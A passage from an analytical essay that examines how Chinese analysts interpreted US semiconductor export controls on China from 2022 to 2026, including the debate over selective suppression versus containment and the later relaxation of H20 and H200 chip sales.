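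### Analysts who drew distinctions

In July 2023, Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, said the chip policy was not a straightforward decoupling from China's economy. He said it seemed designed to curb China's high-technology projects, slow its technical progress and disrupt international research cooperation. This account of his view comes from *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy* (Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023), which summarises an interview with him for China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper.

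This is selective suppression, or very close to it, but the evidence is modest. The words are the newspaper's, and the audience was foreign. The summary does not include Yan's reasons or make clear whether Yan thought Washington wanted to slow Chinese technology for its own sake or to limit China's power in general.

The two economists explain the "small yard" in more detail, citing three tests from the American researcher Samm Sacks for deciding which technologies belong inside it: a close connection to the military, relative scarcity in China, and American leadership in the field. Only the first test concerns danger. The other two concern whether a control would work, since withholding a technology achieves little if China already makes it or the United States cannot supply it. A government could apply all three tests whether it cared only about security or mainly wanted to stay ahead.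 The economists think the United States mainly wants to stay ahead, and that the controls are meant to slow the spread of technology to China and make innovation there more expensive.

Liu gives the fullest account of a graded policy, in which the grading also depended on how far ahead the United States was in each technology. Where the United States was well ahead, as in chip design, it protected its lead. Where China was catching up, as in telecommunications, it worked with allies to exclude Chinese companies and set common standards. In batteries, where China led, it spent money to catch up. For less important technologies, Liu writes, Washington tended to ease the pressure or even cooperate to a limited extent.

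So far, Liu's account is consistent with selective suppression, but Liu explains the grading as a response to practical limits. Regulators could not keep up with every new technology, American companies wanted to go on selling to China, and Biden's advisers were experienced officials who disliked Trump's indiscriminate approach. Concentrating on a few fields made the policy cheaper and easier to sustain. In Liu's view, the policy still aimed, as it had under Trump, to hold back China's technological rise and preserve American dominance. The article's English abstract calls the result "laddering decoupling", and Liu considers it more confusing and more dangerous for China than Trump's version because it looks moderate.

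Shen and Mo's *The Biden Administration's Scientific and Technological Competition Strategy toward China* lists "competition to weaken China" among the three pillars of Biden's policy. Liu applies the same idea to American investment at home, arguing that Washington strengthened itself as a means of weakening China. Liu also quotes Sullivan's remark that the United States should worry less about slowing China down and more about running faster itself, which on its face is evidence for a limited aim. If investment, restraint and restrictions all count as signs of an intention to weaken China, it is hard to think of an American policy that would count as evidence against it.

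Liu makes one testable claim, that the yard keeps growing, but some of the support for it is weak. Liu lists the CHIPS and Science Act, American tax credits for clean energy and a $7 billion hydrogen programme, and infers that officials have put energy and other resources under strict control. These measures subsidise American industry and don't stop Chinese companies from buying anything. The withdrawal of the RTX 4090 is a better example, and the controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, after Liu's article came out, are better still. But both concern advanced computing, so they show growth only within the field that selective suppression would cover.

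On the purpose of the policy, then, Liu leans towards comprehensive containment, while most of the detail in the article supports selective suppression.

There is much less evidence of CASS's view. In 2023 its journal *American Studies* published an article by Long Chunsheng and Yuan Zheng on US technology strategy towards China. Liu cites it only to define a technology strategy as the measures a government takes to develop and use science in the national interest, and that definition has no bearing on American motives. The CASS list of global risks includes the phrase "targeted decoupling of supply chains", which would fit the selective suppression reading, but the list came out nine months before the first chip rule.

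Tao Wenzhao, an honorary member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), wrote for China-US Focus in December 2024 that nobody wins a war, "either shooting wars or technology wars". Tao was discussing a new US-China agreement on scientific cooperation, which was narrower than the old one but, in Tao's opinion, still good for both countries. The term "technology war" implies that the United States intends harm, but not how extensive that harm is meant to be. None of this establishes a CASS view on the purpose of the chip rules.

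### The security case

None of these mainland authors accepts that the rules were only a targeted security measure, though Liu comes closest. Liu agrees that fast-moving technologies create new security problems for governments, and argues that ChatGPT, for example, would pose unavoidable risks to a state if people used it for political ends. Liu also treats the Biden administration's fear as sincere, writing that the administration "wrongly" believes Chinese innovation threatens American security.

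That is a larger concession than it seems, because a government acting on a mistaken fear is still acting for security reasons. But Liu concludes that the United States has no legitimate grounds for containing Chinese technology, citing Beijing's assurances that China will never seek hegemony. If true, those assurances would show that the fear was unfounded, but American officials could still have sincerely felt it.

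The analysts may disagree with Washington because they find its case unconvincing. They have good reason to doubt it, since Sullivan and the Commerce Department described aims that went beyond weapons. An analyst can also accept that advanced chips have military uses and still think the United States would have restricted them anyway.

The other explanation is that publicly taking the American side was politically risky. A commentary in People's Daily (2025), the Communist Party's newspaper, described American pressure on other countries to avoid Huawei's AI chips as "economic bullying and protectionism" that was "framed as a matter of national security". An analyst who sided with the Americans would be contradicting the Party's paper on a dispute that was costing Chinese companies money. To make the case properly, the analyst would also have to discuss what the Chinese army does with advanced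 chips, which is probably a more dangerous subject than American motives. Peking University's report on Chinese technology disappeared over much milder claims. Anyone who agreed with the American side would have more reason to say so in an internal report, or privately to American colleagues, than to publish it.

Because analysts would keep quiet in public whether or not they privately agreed with Washington, their silence is weak evidence of what they believe.

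Hsieh and Chai, who write in Chinese at a Taiwanese defence institute, accept that advanced chips are essential to AI and quantum computing, that both could greatly increase fighting power, and that the technologies Washington restricted are closely tied to the Chinese army's plans for using AI. As Taiwanese defence researchers, they have their own reasons to take that threat seriously. They also call American policy *ezhi* (containment), as mainland critics do, and see no contradiction between containing China and guarding against its army.

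## The argument that the rules were containment

Most of the mainland authors who wrote about the chip rules at length concluded that the United States was using them to contain China. None of them sets out the whole case in order, but its parts fit together as an argument with five premises:

1. American leaders wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips. Zhang and Tang trace the October 2022 rule directly to that wish.
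2. The rules restrict products, equipment, materials and people together. Zhao Minghao calls this a "four in one" form of suppression.
3. The United States pressed its allies to join in, as Chang and Li (2023) argue in *试析美欧日对华“去风险”政策* ("An analysis of US, European and Japanese 'de-risking' policies towards China").
4. The restrictions kept growing. Shen and Mo, in the report that ChinaTalk translated, put this down to an anxiety that each new ban relieves only for a while.
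5. Subsidies at home and restrictions abroad form one strategy. Cai and Wang (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("Strategy of US tech-war toward China"), compare it to the conduct of a war.

The argument's conclusion is that Washington means to contain China. American officials have a reply to each of the five premises, and the premises may support only a narrower conclusion even if they are all true.

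### The largest possible lead

Zhang is a doctoral student in politics at East China Normal University, and Tang is an assistant researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. They treat Sullivan's September 2022 speech as the turning point. The Commerce Department issued its rule three weeks later, and Zhang and Tang describe the result as a change from limited exports to "comprehensive" export controls.

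Zhao took the speech as a sign that Washington would put new obstacles in the way of Chinese research and might even try to "push back" the progress China had already made. Widening a lead is a different aim from undoing a rival's progress, though, and Sullivan's sentence was only about the lead. For the idea of pushing China back, Zhao cites an article in the American magazine Foreign Policy.

Sullivan's speech is good evidence that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese chipmaking. Although a country can lengthen its lead without holding others back, Sullivan also recommended export controls, and the October rule was meant to slow Chinese firms down. The speech is much weaker evidence that Washington wanted to hold back China's growth as a whole, because Sullivan asked for a maximum lead only in "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

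### Products, equipment, materials and people

Zhao considers the October 2022 rule a watershed because of how its parts work together. By Zhao's figures, American companies held 47 per cent of the world chip market in 2020 and mainland Chinese companies 5 per cent. China depended on imports for chipmaking machines and their components, advanced chips and special materials, and was far from self-sufficient in design software. Because the rule covered all of these at once, China had few ways around it.

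Zhang and Tang write that in September 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, and that the October rule extended this order to American and foreign companies in general. The rule also controlled how buyers would use American goods, so that China could not obtain unlisted equipment through third parties. Zhang and Tang argue that the limits on what American citizens could do put chips on the same level as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the fields in which Washington had previously imposed such limits.

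A Japanese account confirms much of this. In November 2022 an article in the Japan Institute for Overseas Investment's series *岐路に立つ中国* ("China at a crossroads") said the new rules appeared to be severe in "a different dimension". Earlier end-use controls had covered military purposes, it explained, but the new ones covered chipmaking and supercomputing as such. They in principle banned materials and testing machines for a plant that might be making advanced chips, even if its work was purely civilian.

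Both Chinese articles overstate the rule's restrictions on individuals. Zhao writes that it barred American citizens and green-card holders from giving China's chip industry any support. Zhang and Tang refer to "specific" chip activities in a heading but omit that qualification from the text below. The rule required a licence, and only for work connected with advanced chips. A ban on all support would have covered makers of washing-machine chips, and would have been evidence of a much wider aim.

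The American reply rests on military-civil fusion. If a chip sold to a Chinese company can end up with the army, so can a chip that a Chinese company makes, so keeping such chips from the army means stopping China from making them. This explains why the rules cover machines and engineers as well as chips, but only by treating the whole advanced chip industry as a military supplier. The rules restricted that one industry very heavily but did not extend across many industries.

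### Pressure on allies

Chang and Li work at the Institute of Japanese Studies of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. They write that the United States set out to encircle and suppress China in the name of "national economic security", and lobbied, courted and pressed Europe and Japan to help. They also write that the United States, Europe and Japan all turned to "de-risking" because they saw that decoupling would hurt them, and that each then set its own goals.

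Zhao describes the pressure in most detail. The United States set up working groups on chips with Japan, held economic security talks with South Korea, and coordinated with the European Union through their trade and technology council. The central effort was "Chip 4", a proposed grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Members would share information about stocks, demand and deliveries to spot shortages early. Washington also wanted them to align their export controls and pass on information about Chinese buyers whose applications they expected to refuse.

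The United States would want early warning of a chip shortage even if China made no chips, because it depends so heavily on Taiwan. Zhao reports an American government estimate that the United States imported 90 per cent of its advanced chips from the island. Only the shared export controls are evidence of an attempt to hold China back.

The allies also resisted. According to Zhang and Tang, South Korea at first did not answer the invitation to join Chip 4. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington should not expect the Netherlands to copy its measures. Zhao notes that the Dutch rule of June 2023 left out the less advanced immersion lithography machines.

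In February 2023, Gu Wenjun, chief analyst at the semiconductor research firm ICwise, argued that Japan and the Netherlands had acted under American pressure and still wanted to support China's production of older chips. *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls* (Zhang and Welch 2023) includes a translation of his article. If Gu was right, the United States got its allies' help with advanced chips and left them a good deal of business in older ones.

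### Why the restrictions kept growing

Shen and Mo's report, "From 'Prevention' to 'Containment'", finished shortly before the October rule, has the most original explanation of why one ban follows another.

Shen and Mo argue that the real contest between the United States and China is over economic development and domestic government, and that chips are only a small part of it. In their view, the United States wants to "lock up" China's rise but has no tool as effective as its Cold War strategy against the Soviet Union. Chips are one of the few fields where it can still do visible harm, so politicians treat them as a symbol of American strength. Shen and Mo describe a cycle in which each ban relieves some of policymakers' anxiety about China and leaves them feeling a little smug, then new worries build up until they drive the government to another ban.

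Domestic politics keeps the cycle going. A ban lets officials show they have acted on American decline, and politicians can use it in election campaigns. The technical details are so complicated that a small group in Washington can control the discussion.

Shen and Mo's forecast that more bans would follow proved correct within weeks, but it is less impressive because they already knew that the Biden administration planned tighter controls on AI and chipmaking. Anxiety is also hard to measure separately from the bans it is supposed to explain.

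American officials explained the later rounds more simply, saying that companies had found ways around the earlier ones. The October 2023 revision supports this explanation, because it replaced the test that Nvidia had designed its chips to pass. Anxiety might explain why Washington acted at all, but not why it changed that test.

The controls also spread to more companies. Zhao counts more than 200 Chinese companies and research institutes that the United States put on the Entity List between January 2021 and 2023, including the memory maker YMTC, the AI chip designer Cambricon and the toolmaker SMEE. The Japan Institute for Overseas Investment points out that Washington first devised its broad version of the foreign direct product rule to stop Huawei from getting phone chips from TSMC, then applied it to many more companies and products in 2022.

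The treatment of Huawei is the best evidence that the restrictions spread beyond advanced computing. In January 2023 the Biden administration reportedly stopped issuing licences for any exports to the company. An investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, translated by Zhang and Welch, found that Huawei still needed Qualcomm's 4G chips for its phones and Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors for its personal computers. Cai and Wang add that in 2024, after Huawei released a laptop with an Intel processor that could run AI functions, Washington withdrew licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm keep supplying the company. Phones and laptops are not used to train frontier AI models. However, these measures applied to one company that Washington already regarded as a security threat, and other Chinese firms could still buy such chips.

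Shen and Mo's account also fits badly with the rest of the case for containment. They describe a government that reaches "compulsively" for whatever produces a quick result, while the other authors describe one with a plan. Both could be partly true, but the more the bans came from anxiety and elections, the less evidence they provide of a long-term strategy.

### Subsidies at home, denial abroad

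Cai and Wang make the most ambitious attempt to show that there was a plan. Cai is a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, and Wang is a master's student there in international relations. They divide American policy into defence and attack. The defensive side builds up American strength through research plans, training and subsidies. For the attacking side they borrow from the study of military coercion, especially the work of the American scholars Robert Pape and Thomas Schelling. They leave out two strategies, decapitation and intimidation, as rare in technological competition, and apply the other four to American policy:

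- Attrition wears down an enemy's resources. Cai and Wang put limits on investment, visas and scientific exchange here.
- Punishment hits valuable targets to weaken the enemy's will. Their example is the exclusion of Chinese companies from American telecommunications. Huawei's sales in the Americas fell from 52.5 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.4 billion in 2023.
- Denial destroys the enemy's ability to fight. This is where they place export controls, including those on chips.
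- Risk threatens an escalation that might get out of hand. They apply this to technology alliances that would leave China isolated.

The scheme brings together policies that other authors treat separately, but it fits some of them loosely. An alliance that shares export controls is not much like a crisis that might run out of control. Coercion in war also seeks a concession that the enemy could make to stop the pain, and the closest Cai and Wang come to naming one is that China should stop competing. They can also fit opposite policies into the scheme, counting US visa restrictions on Chinese science students as attrition and easier US immigration for foreign scientists as eroding other countries' advantage in talent. Liu's argument that American investment at home was a way of weakening China had the same problem.

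Zhao has more direct evidence that subsidies and controls belonged together. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for American chip research and manufacturing, and its "guardrails" restricted what companies that took the money could do in China. Raimondo and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, urged Congress to pass the act in a letter that cited China's investment of $150 billion in chips since 2014. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, warned that without it the United States would probably lose its place as the world's largest economy. Schumer's remark supports the containment case because it concerns China's overall rise, but he was arguing for a subsidy, which would not stop China from growing.

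The American reply is that the subsidies had a purpose other than containing China, and most of the evidence for this comes from the Chinese authors. Zhang and Tang trace Biden's chip policy to the global shortage of 2020, which alerted Washington to the danger of relying on factories concentrated in one region. That danger might have led even a government with no wish to contain China to adopt much the same policy.

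Zhang and Tang also show that the policy's subsidies and export controls worked against each other. The subsidies were meant to bring production home, but controls on exports from the United States gave American toolmakers a reason to build abroad. The share of KLA's assets held overseas rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 66 per cent in 2020, and that of Applied Materials from 13 per cent in 2005 to 40 per cent in 2020. All of that growth came before the 2022 rule, and some of it before the earlier controls on Huawei, so export controls can explain only part of it. Zhang and Tang find other conflicts too. Congress took two years to pass the act, by which time the shortage had eased and parts of the industry had too much capacity, and American securities rules still allowed companies to spend their own cash on share buybacks while they took public money for factories.

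The guardrails tied the subsidies and controls together in law, but the policy also had to satisfy voters, chip companies and legislators with factories in their districts. It looks more like a collection of aims, including holding back China's chip industry, than a single coordinated strategy.

### American sources for American motives

Zhao's article has about a hundred footnotes. Only eight cite anything in Chinese, and those include a translated American book and the Chinese website of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Most of the other footnotes cite American sources.

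Zhao rightly cites the White House and the Commerce Department many times, since their publications are evidence of what Washington intended. The problem is that when Zhao turns from what the United States did to why, the sources are usually commentators. Zhao takes the "four in one" description from a paper by Gregory Allen, who ran the AI centre at CSIS. The claim that the rule aimed to freeze China's own chip research comes from Allen and other experts, by way of the New York Times and Yahoo Finance. The New York Times is also the source for the claim that American strategists see the chip contest as a matter of life and death.

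Zhao's strongest claim, for which the article cites no source, is that the "deeper" American aim is the stagnation or even regression of China's chip technology and industry, which would weaken China in AI and quantum computing. The limits on people give this some support, because machines produce less over time without engineers to maintain them. But none of the American officials Zhao quotes says that regression is an aim.

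American experts often know more about Washington than Chinese scholars can, and few readers would suspect them of repeating Chinese propaganda. But they also have reasons to exaggerate the controls' effects, whether to praise the policy or to warn against it. Chinese articles that draw on the same few Americans do not independently confirm one another.

Zhang and Tang rely more on official documents for their account of the rule, citing Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department's announcement and the text of the rule. Their evidence is better than Zhao's and leads to a more modest conclusion, that Washington had turned to comprehensive export controls to limit the growth of China's chip industry.

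### A belief older than the rules

Chinese analysts were writing about American containment in chips well before there was a chip rule. The scholar Yu Nanping did so in a January 2021 article. That March, Chen (2021) argued in *Chip Wars and Decoupling*, an article for a Peking University institute, that the United States wanted to squeeze China out of its semiconductor supply chains. Zhao published an article on American technology policy the same year, titled "Integrated suppression" (统合性压制). In 2024, Han and Xiong described the rivalry as an "era of all-element confrontation", a phrase they took from a 2021 paper.

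The fullest early example of this argument is a 2021 report from Shandong University, *中美全面竞争下的半导体竞争* ("Semiconductor competition under all-round competition between China and the United States"). It argued that Biden had rejected complete decoupling and was turning from "hard" military and political containment to a "soft" kind that worked through allies and rules. It said Washington would concentrate on the advanced technologies it dominated and build a supply chain "without China" to create two separate markets.

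An analyst who already believed this in 2021 would probably have seen containment in almost any rule issued in 2022. The agreement among Chinese authors after October 2022 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had started out undecided. But they had reasons for their belief, since the United States had already cut Huawei off from TSMC's chips. Their theory also deserves some credit because the Shandong report correctly predicted that American policy would become more precise and focus on technologies where the United States led. Separate markets did not follow, however, because trade in older chips and tools continued.

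The first reactions in October 2022 also suggest that the rule confirmed what people already thought. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* collected statements from the week after the rule came out. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security and of using export controls to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". The China Semiconductor Industry Association complained of a "discriminating trade policy". Both objections concern companies and trade, so they are narrower than the academic case, which concerns China's rise. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, made the broader claim that the Americans feared China would overtake them in total output within ten years, and dismissed the controls as the "same-old routine".

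The rule's severity did surprise people. The industry ministry called emergency meetings with leading chip companies to assess the damage, according to ICAS (2022), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations. Independent commentators in China wrote frankly that the effects might be devastating. Officials were more restrained, probably for the reason ChinaTalk gives: the Communist Party's national congress opened that week, and nobody wanted to draw attention to a setback for one of the Party's main goals.

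By February 2023 the official language had broadened. A People's Daily column that Zhang and Welch treat as a signal of the leadership's position referred to American "containment and suppression", and argued that these had not stopped China from leading the world in goods trade for six years. Around the same time, Wu Zihao, a former TSMC employee, estimated in an article that even with unlimited state resources China could make only 28-nanometre chips with entirely Chinese equipment by 2030. Chinese plants were already making far more advanced chips with foreign machines. Wu also attacked the domestic industry's boastfulness, and the article disappeared from WeChat within a day. Wu and People's Daily disagreed about how much harm the controls would do, but both assumed that Washington intended harm.

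### From holding back chips to holding back China

The five premises give good support to the claim of selective suppression. Military-civil fusion, raised in reply, may explain why the United States imposed the restrictions, but it does not narrow their target.

The conclusion that the rules were comprehensive containment requires a sixth premise, that the United States was holding back Chinese chips in order to hold back China as a whole. Zhao comes close to supplying it. The article starts from the idea that a country's level of technology largely determines its economic and military strength, and if American officials agree, they must expect weaker chips to mean a weaker China. But an official who wanted only to slow Chinese military AI could foresee and accept that wider damage without aiming at it. Even the "deeper" aim that Zhao attributes to the United States concerns chips and the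 technologies that depend on them.

Cai and Wang defend the missing premise with a theory of international relations. They argue that when a rising power approaches the strength of the dominant one, the dominant power may fight a preventive war to keep its position. They point out that China's economy grew from 40 to 64 per cent of the size of America's between 2010 and 2023. Over the same period, China's annual patent applications rose from 391,000 to 1.68 million, while America's rose from 490,000 to 598,000. On this view, Washington's fear of decline explains everything from tariffs to chip rules. The figures show that China was catching up, but not that American officials reasoned as the theory predicts. Cai and Wang also cite the renewal of the two countries' science agreement in December 2024 as a sign that cooperation still had value.

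Direct evidence would have to come from American statements about China in general, most obviously the National Security Strategy of October 2022. The SIIS panel's comments, as ChinaTalk translated them, concern that strategy and not the chip rules. Su Liuqiang thought the aim was still to preserve American hegemony, as under the two previous administrations. Shao Yuqun pointed to the phrases "out-competing China" and "decisive decade", the second of which gave a timetable for the contest.

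Wang Zhongmei, who directs the institute's research on international economics, was the most specific. Wang saw two objectives in American economic policy. The first was to curb key Chinese industries, which is close to selective suppression. The second was to stop China from improving its position in the regional economy and move supply chains to America's allies, which is much closer to comprehensive containment. Qin and Jiang of Fudan later wrote, similarly, that Washington was trying to break the momentum of China's rise.

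The strategy has evidence for both sides. Asia News Network's *US unveils security plan that mainly targets China* (2022) reported that it named China as "America's most consequential geopolitical challenge" and called for the United States to outcompete it, but also described China as central to the global economy and left room for cooperation. Zhou Yuyuan, a member of the Shanghai panel, noticed that the Americans were offering to work with rivals in Africa on food shortages and epidemics.

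A case in Zhang and Tang suggests that the sixth premise may not be necessary. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips. Washington responded with tax breaks and a research consortium for its own companies, then helped South Korea and Taiwan build up their chip industries, partly to weaken Japan's position. These measures were milder than those of 2022, but they show that the United States was willing to act against a rival's chip industry for the sake of its own lead in chips, even when the rival was an ally and no military threat.

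## How analysts read the rules that were relaxed

From the summer of 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China some chips that US rules had blocked. This is hard to explain if the controls are meant to contain China, because advanced chips make Chinese AI companies stronger. Most Chinese analysts who wrote about the change thought US intentions had stayed the same, but they gave different reasons why Washington had relaxed the rules.

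### The H20 and the H200

The first reversal concerned the H20. The administration halted sales in April 2025 and told Nvidia about three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It treated AMD's MI308 the same way. In return, the companies had to give the government about 15 per cent of the revenue, Lu and Cai (2025) write in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*. They had paid no such share before April, so the terms were still worse than before.

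The decision on the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, went further. A policy issued in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to send the chip to China, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University explain in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). A chip qualified if its "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The policy also ruled out military use, capped sales volumes and required independent testing. More advanced designs such as Nvidia's B30A stayed off limits, Domino Theory reported in May. H200s travelled to China through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts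 H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

For months hardly any Nvidia H200 chips reached China. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler does not seem to have been the obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

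Beijing was also restricting the chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China let in the first deliveries, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and under its own case-by-case import licences. The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

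Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, then stopped. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced this on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The Commerce Department had released its rule on remote computing a day or two earlier. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies starts above 12 million units of processing performance. About 570 chips at the January policy's performance ceiling would reach that level. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts many American-owned buyers.

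### A forecast that controls would only increase

A research team at the technology and cybersecurity institute of the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR, 2025) wrote the first Chinese interpretation within days of the May 2025 announcement that Washington would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. CICIR published the commentary on its own WeChat account, so it is better evidence of CICIR's thinking than an outside author's article in its journal.

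The team argued that the Trump administration and Nvidia had disliked the rule because it burdened American companies, damaged cooperation with allies and might drive other countries towards China. It did not read these objections as a wish to be easier on China. It thought the Commerce Department had issued guidance with the repeal, including a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, to prevent confusion until new rules arrived and to signal what they would contain. Since so much of the guidance concerned China, the team concluded that American *eya* of Chinese AI had entered its "Trump 2.0 era" and that export controls on China would "only increase, not decrease" (只增不减).

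The commentary sums up American strategy with a pun on a Chinese saying about household finance, which recommends "opening the source and economising on the flow". The team replaced "economising on" with a character that sounds the same but means "cutting off". In their version, the United States opens the source for its own AI and cuts off the flow of China's. Sinocism's translation has "open source" and "diversion", which an English reader could easily mistake for a reference to open-source software.

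The team was right about the repeal itself. The Diffusion Rule had offered China nothing, so its removal was no concession.

The forecast was less accurate. The H20 ban was in force when the team wrote, and Washington lifted it that summer. The affiliates rule of September 2025 tightened controls, but the department suspended it six weeks later. The H200 policy followed in January. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft rule that would have required government approval for large purchases of AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Yao and Li quote a White House official who told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls.

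The November 2026 rule fits the forecast better, although the same document abolished the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since 2022 as expansion, "albeit in fits and starts", and a forecast of such uneven expansion would have been accurate. By late 2026, controls on computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad were tighter than in May 2025, while controls on the chips they imported were looser, at least on paper.

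*美国人工智能管控政策与企业出海风险* ("US AI controls and the risks for companies expanding abroad"), a July 2026 report from Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, describes American policy in 2026 as "restrict, relax, retighten" (限制—放松—再收紧). This is more accurate than "only increase", which leaves out the relaxation. The report was published before the November rule and was meant to help Chinese companies judge the risks of operating abroad. A company deciding where to put a data centre needs to know that the rules may loosen and then tighten again.

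### Why Washington might sell the chips

Wang Ning, an associate researcher at the Commerce Ministry's research academy, gave more weight to the loosening in *打压中国，美国新芯片政策难如愿* ("America's new chip policy to suppress China is unlikely to succeed"), written for Huanqiu, the Global Times website, about a week after the repeal. Wang (2025) saw one policy that loosened controls and another that tightened them, each for a different reason.

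Wang thought Washington had loosened the rules because American technology companies resented the limits, Trump had promised them less regulation, and Chinese chips were improving. Keeping broad restrictions would have made American chipmakers lose foreign customers faster. But the guidance on Ascend chips convinced Wang that Washington still intended to slow Chinese AI. It had previously tried to stop Chinese developers from obtaining computing power, and now it was trying to stop Chinese chipmakers from selling chips abroad, where they might build a user base.

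The American reply is that the guidance enforced existing law. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that the warning applied to foreign firms as well as American ones, and that the Ascend chips allegedly violated US export controls. But a warning to customers everywhere also limits Huawei's market, so Wang is right about the effect. Wang overstates the loosening, though, by describing the repeal as if it had replaced export limits on AI chips with advice, when the controls on sales to China remained.

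Wang wrote before the H20 went back on sale, but the reasoning applies well to its return. A government that worries its companies will lose markets has reason to let them sell to China, even if it would prefer China to have fewer chips.

Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University offer a less charitable explanation. By their account, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, approached or surpassed Western models on important tests with a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, while Huawei and Cambricon were closing in on Nvidia. They argue that staying ahead was enough for Washington while the United States led by a generation, but that its aim changed from "continuing to lead" to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距) once performance was similar.

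The methods changed along with the aim. Lu and Cai write that the "small yard, high fence" had become a "large yard with deep walls" (大院深墙), covering companies, finance, computing power and talent. They call this a "comprehensive blockade", but they describe a wide range of methods directed at Chinese AI, which amounts to selective suppression. Elsewhere they write of "selective decoupling".

In this scheme, the resumption of H20 sales to China was a tactical loosening within a blockade. Lu and Cai argue that it only looked like a relaxation, because the conditions made each sale more expensive and the chips easier to track. The sales also took market share in China from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, while the US government gained money and security.

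Some of Lu and Cai's evidence is doubtful. They list "location verification", a check on where a chip is, among the conditions for the H20, but Yao and Li still described it as a proposal in Congress the following March. Lu and Cai also write that the Commerce Department imposed controls on cloud computing, model weights and even research papers in March 2025. They cite no source for this, and the department's rule on remote computing came twenty months later.

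Their point about Huawei is better, because it identifies a conflict of interest within China. Chinese AI developers want Nvidia's chips, and Chinese chipmakers want those developers as customers. A ban hurts the developers and protects Huawei from competition, while sales do the opposite. Whatever Washington decides about the H20 will therefore harm some Chinese industry, and an analyst can always present that harm as the purpose. Lu and Cai do this twice, treating the April ban as intended to restrict China's supply of hardware and the July sales as intended to weaken its chipmakers.

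China's limits on imports of the H200 suggest that Beijing also expected American chips to hold back domestic ones. The limits are evidence of what the sales would do, and perhaps of what Chinese officials suspected, but Washington could have allowed the sales for other reasons.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan, a co-author of the paper that compared American technology policy to the conduct of a war, places the second Trump administration in a longer history. In an interview with a Chinese news site, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai describes three stages:

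- In Trump's first term, Washington treated technology as a security matter and acted against particular companies and transactions. It asked who might obtain a given technology.
- Under Biden it built a system of controls on the whole process by which China develops advanced AI, from chip design to model training. It asked what set the upper limit on China's abilities.
- In Trump's second term it is competing to have the world adopt American AI, including the chips, models and standards.

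In this view, a chip sale can serve American strategy because customers who buy American hardware are likely to keep using American software. In August 2025, China Daily had already described a move from a technology blockade to a plan for dominating global markets.

Cai says that Trump's repeals of Biden's executive orders on AI "in no sense" amounted to a relaxation of competition with China, but Cai did not discuss the H20 or H200 sales in the interview. The third stage also explains sales to Indonesia or Brazil more easily than sales to China, because the official programme for exporting American AI is aimed at allies and partners.

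Other parts of the interview make the sales look less like strategy. Cai says that the Commerce Department has to weigh China's military and AI strength against the markets American firms would lose, that Nvidia lobbies to keep selling all but its best products, and that policy under Trump has become more transactional and gives officials more discretion. In *From Technology to Power* (2026), Cai and Wang Yibo write that AI has become an expression of Trump's personal authority as well as of national power. They also note that other Chinese scholars had described a "market turn" in American policy. If the H200 sales came from a bargain between a president and a company, they are weak evidence of any long-term American plan, whether to contain China or to accommodate it.

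### What could count against containment

If analysts treat new restrictions as evidence that Washington wants to contain China, and relaxed restrictions as evidence that it has found a subtler way to do so, then no American decision could count against their interpretation. Its defenders can avoid this problem in two ways, both of which require them to make claims that events could contradict.

One reading separates what Washington wants from what it can sustain. Wang Ning reads the repeal this way, calling it a "compromise with reality". Zhu and Ling argue more broadly that the United States still wants to hold down Chinese technology, but Americans are increasingly divided over China, allies have their own interests, and the gap in national strength has become too small to support the policy for long. If this reading is right, controls can be expected to return wherever the pressure against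 them weakens.

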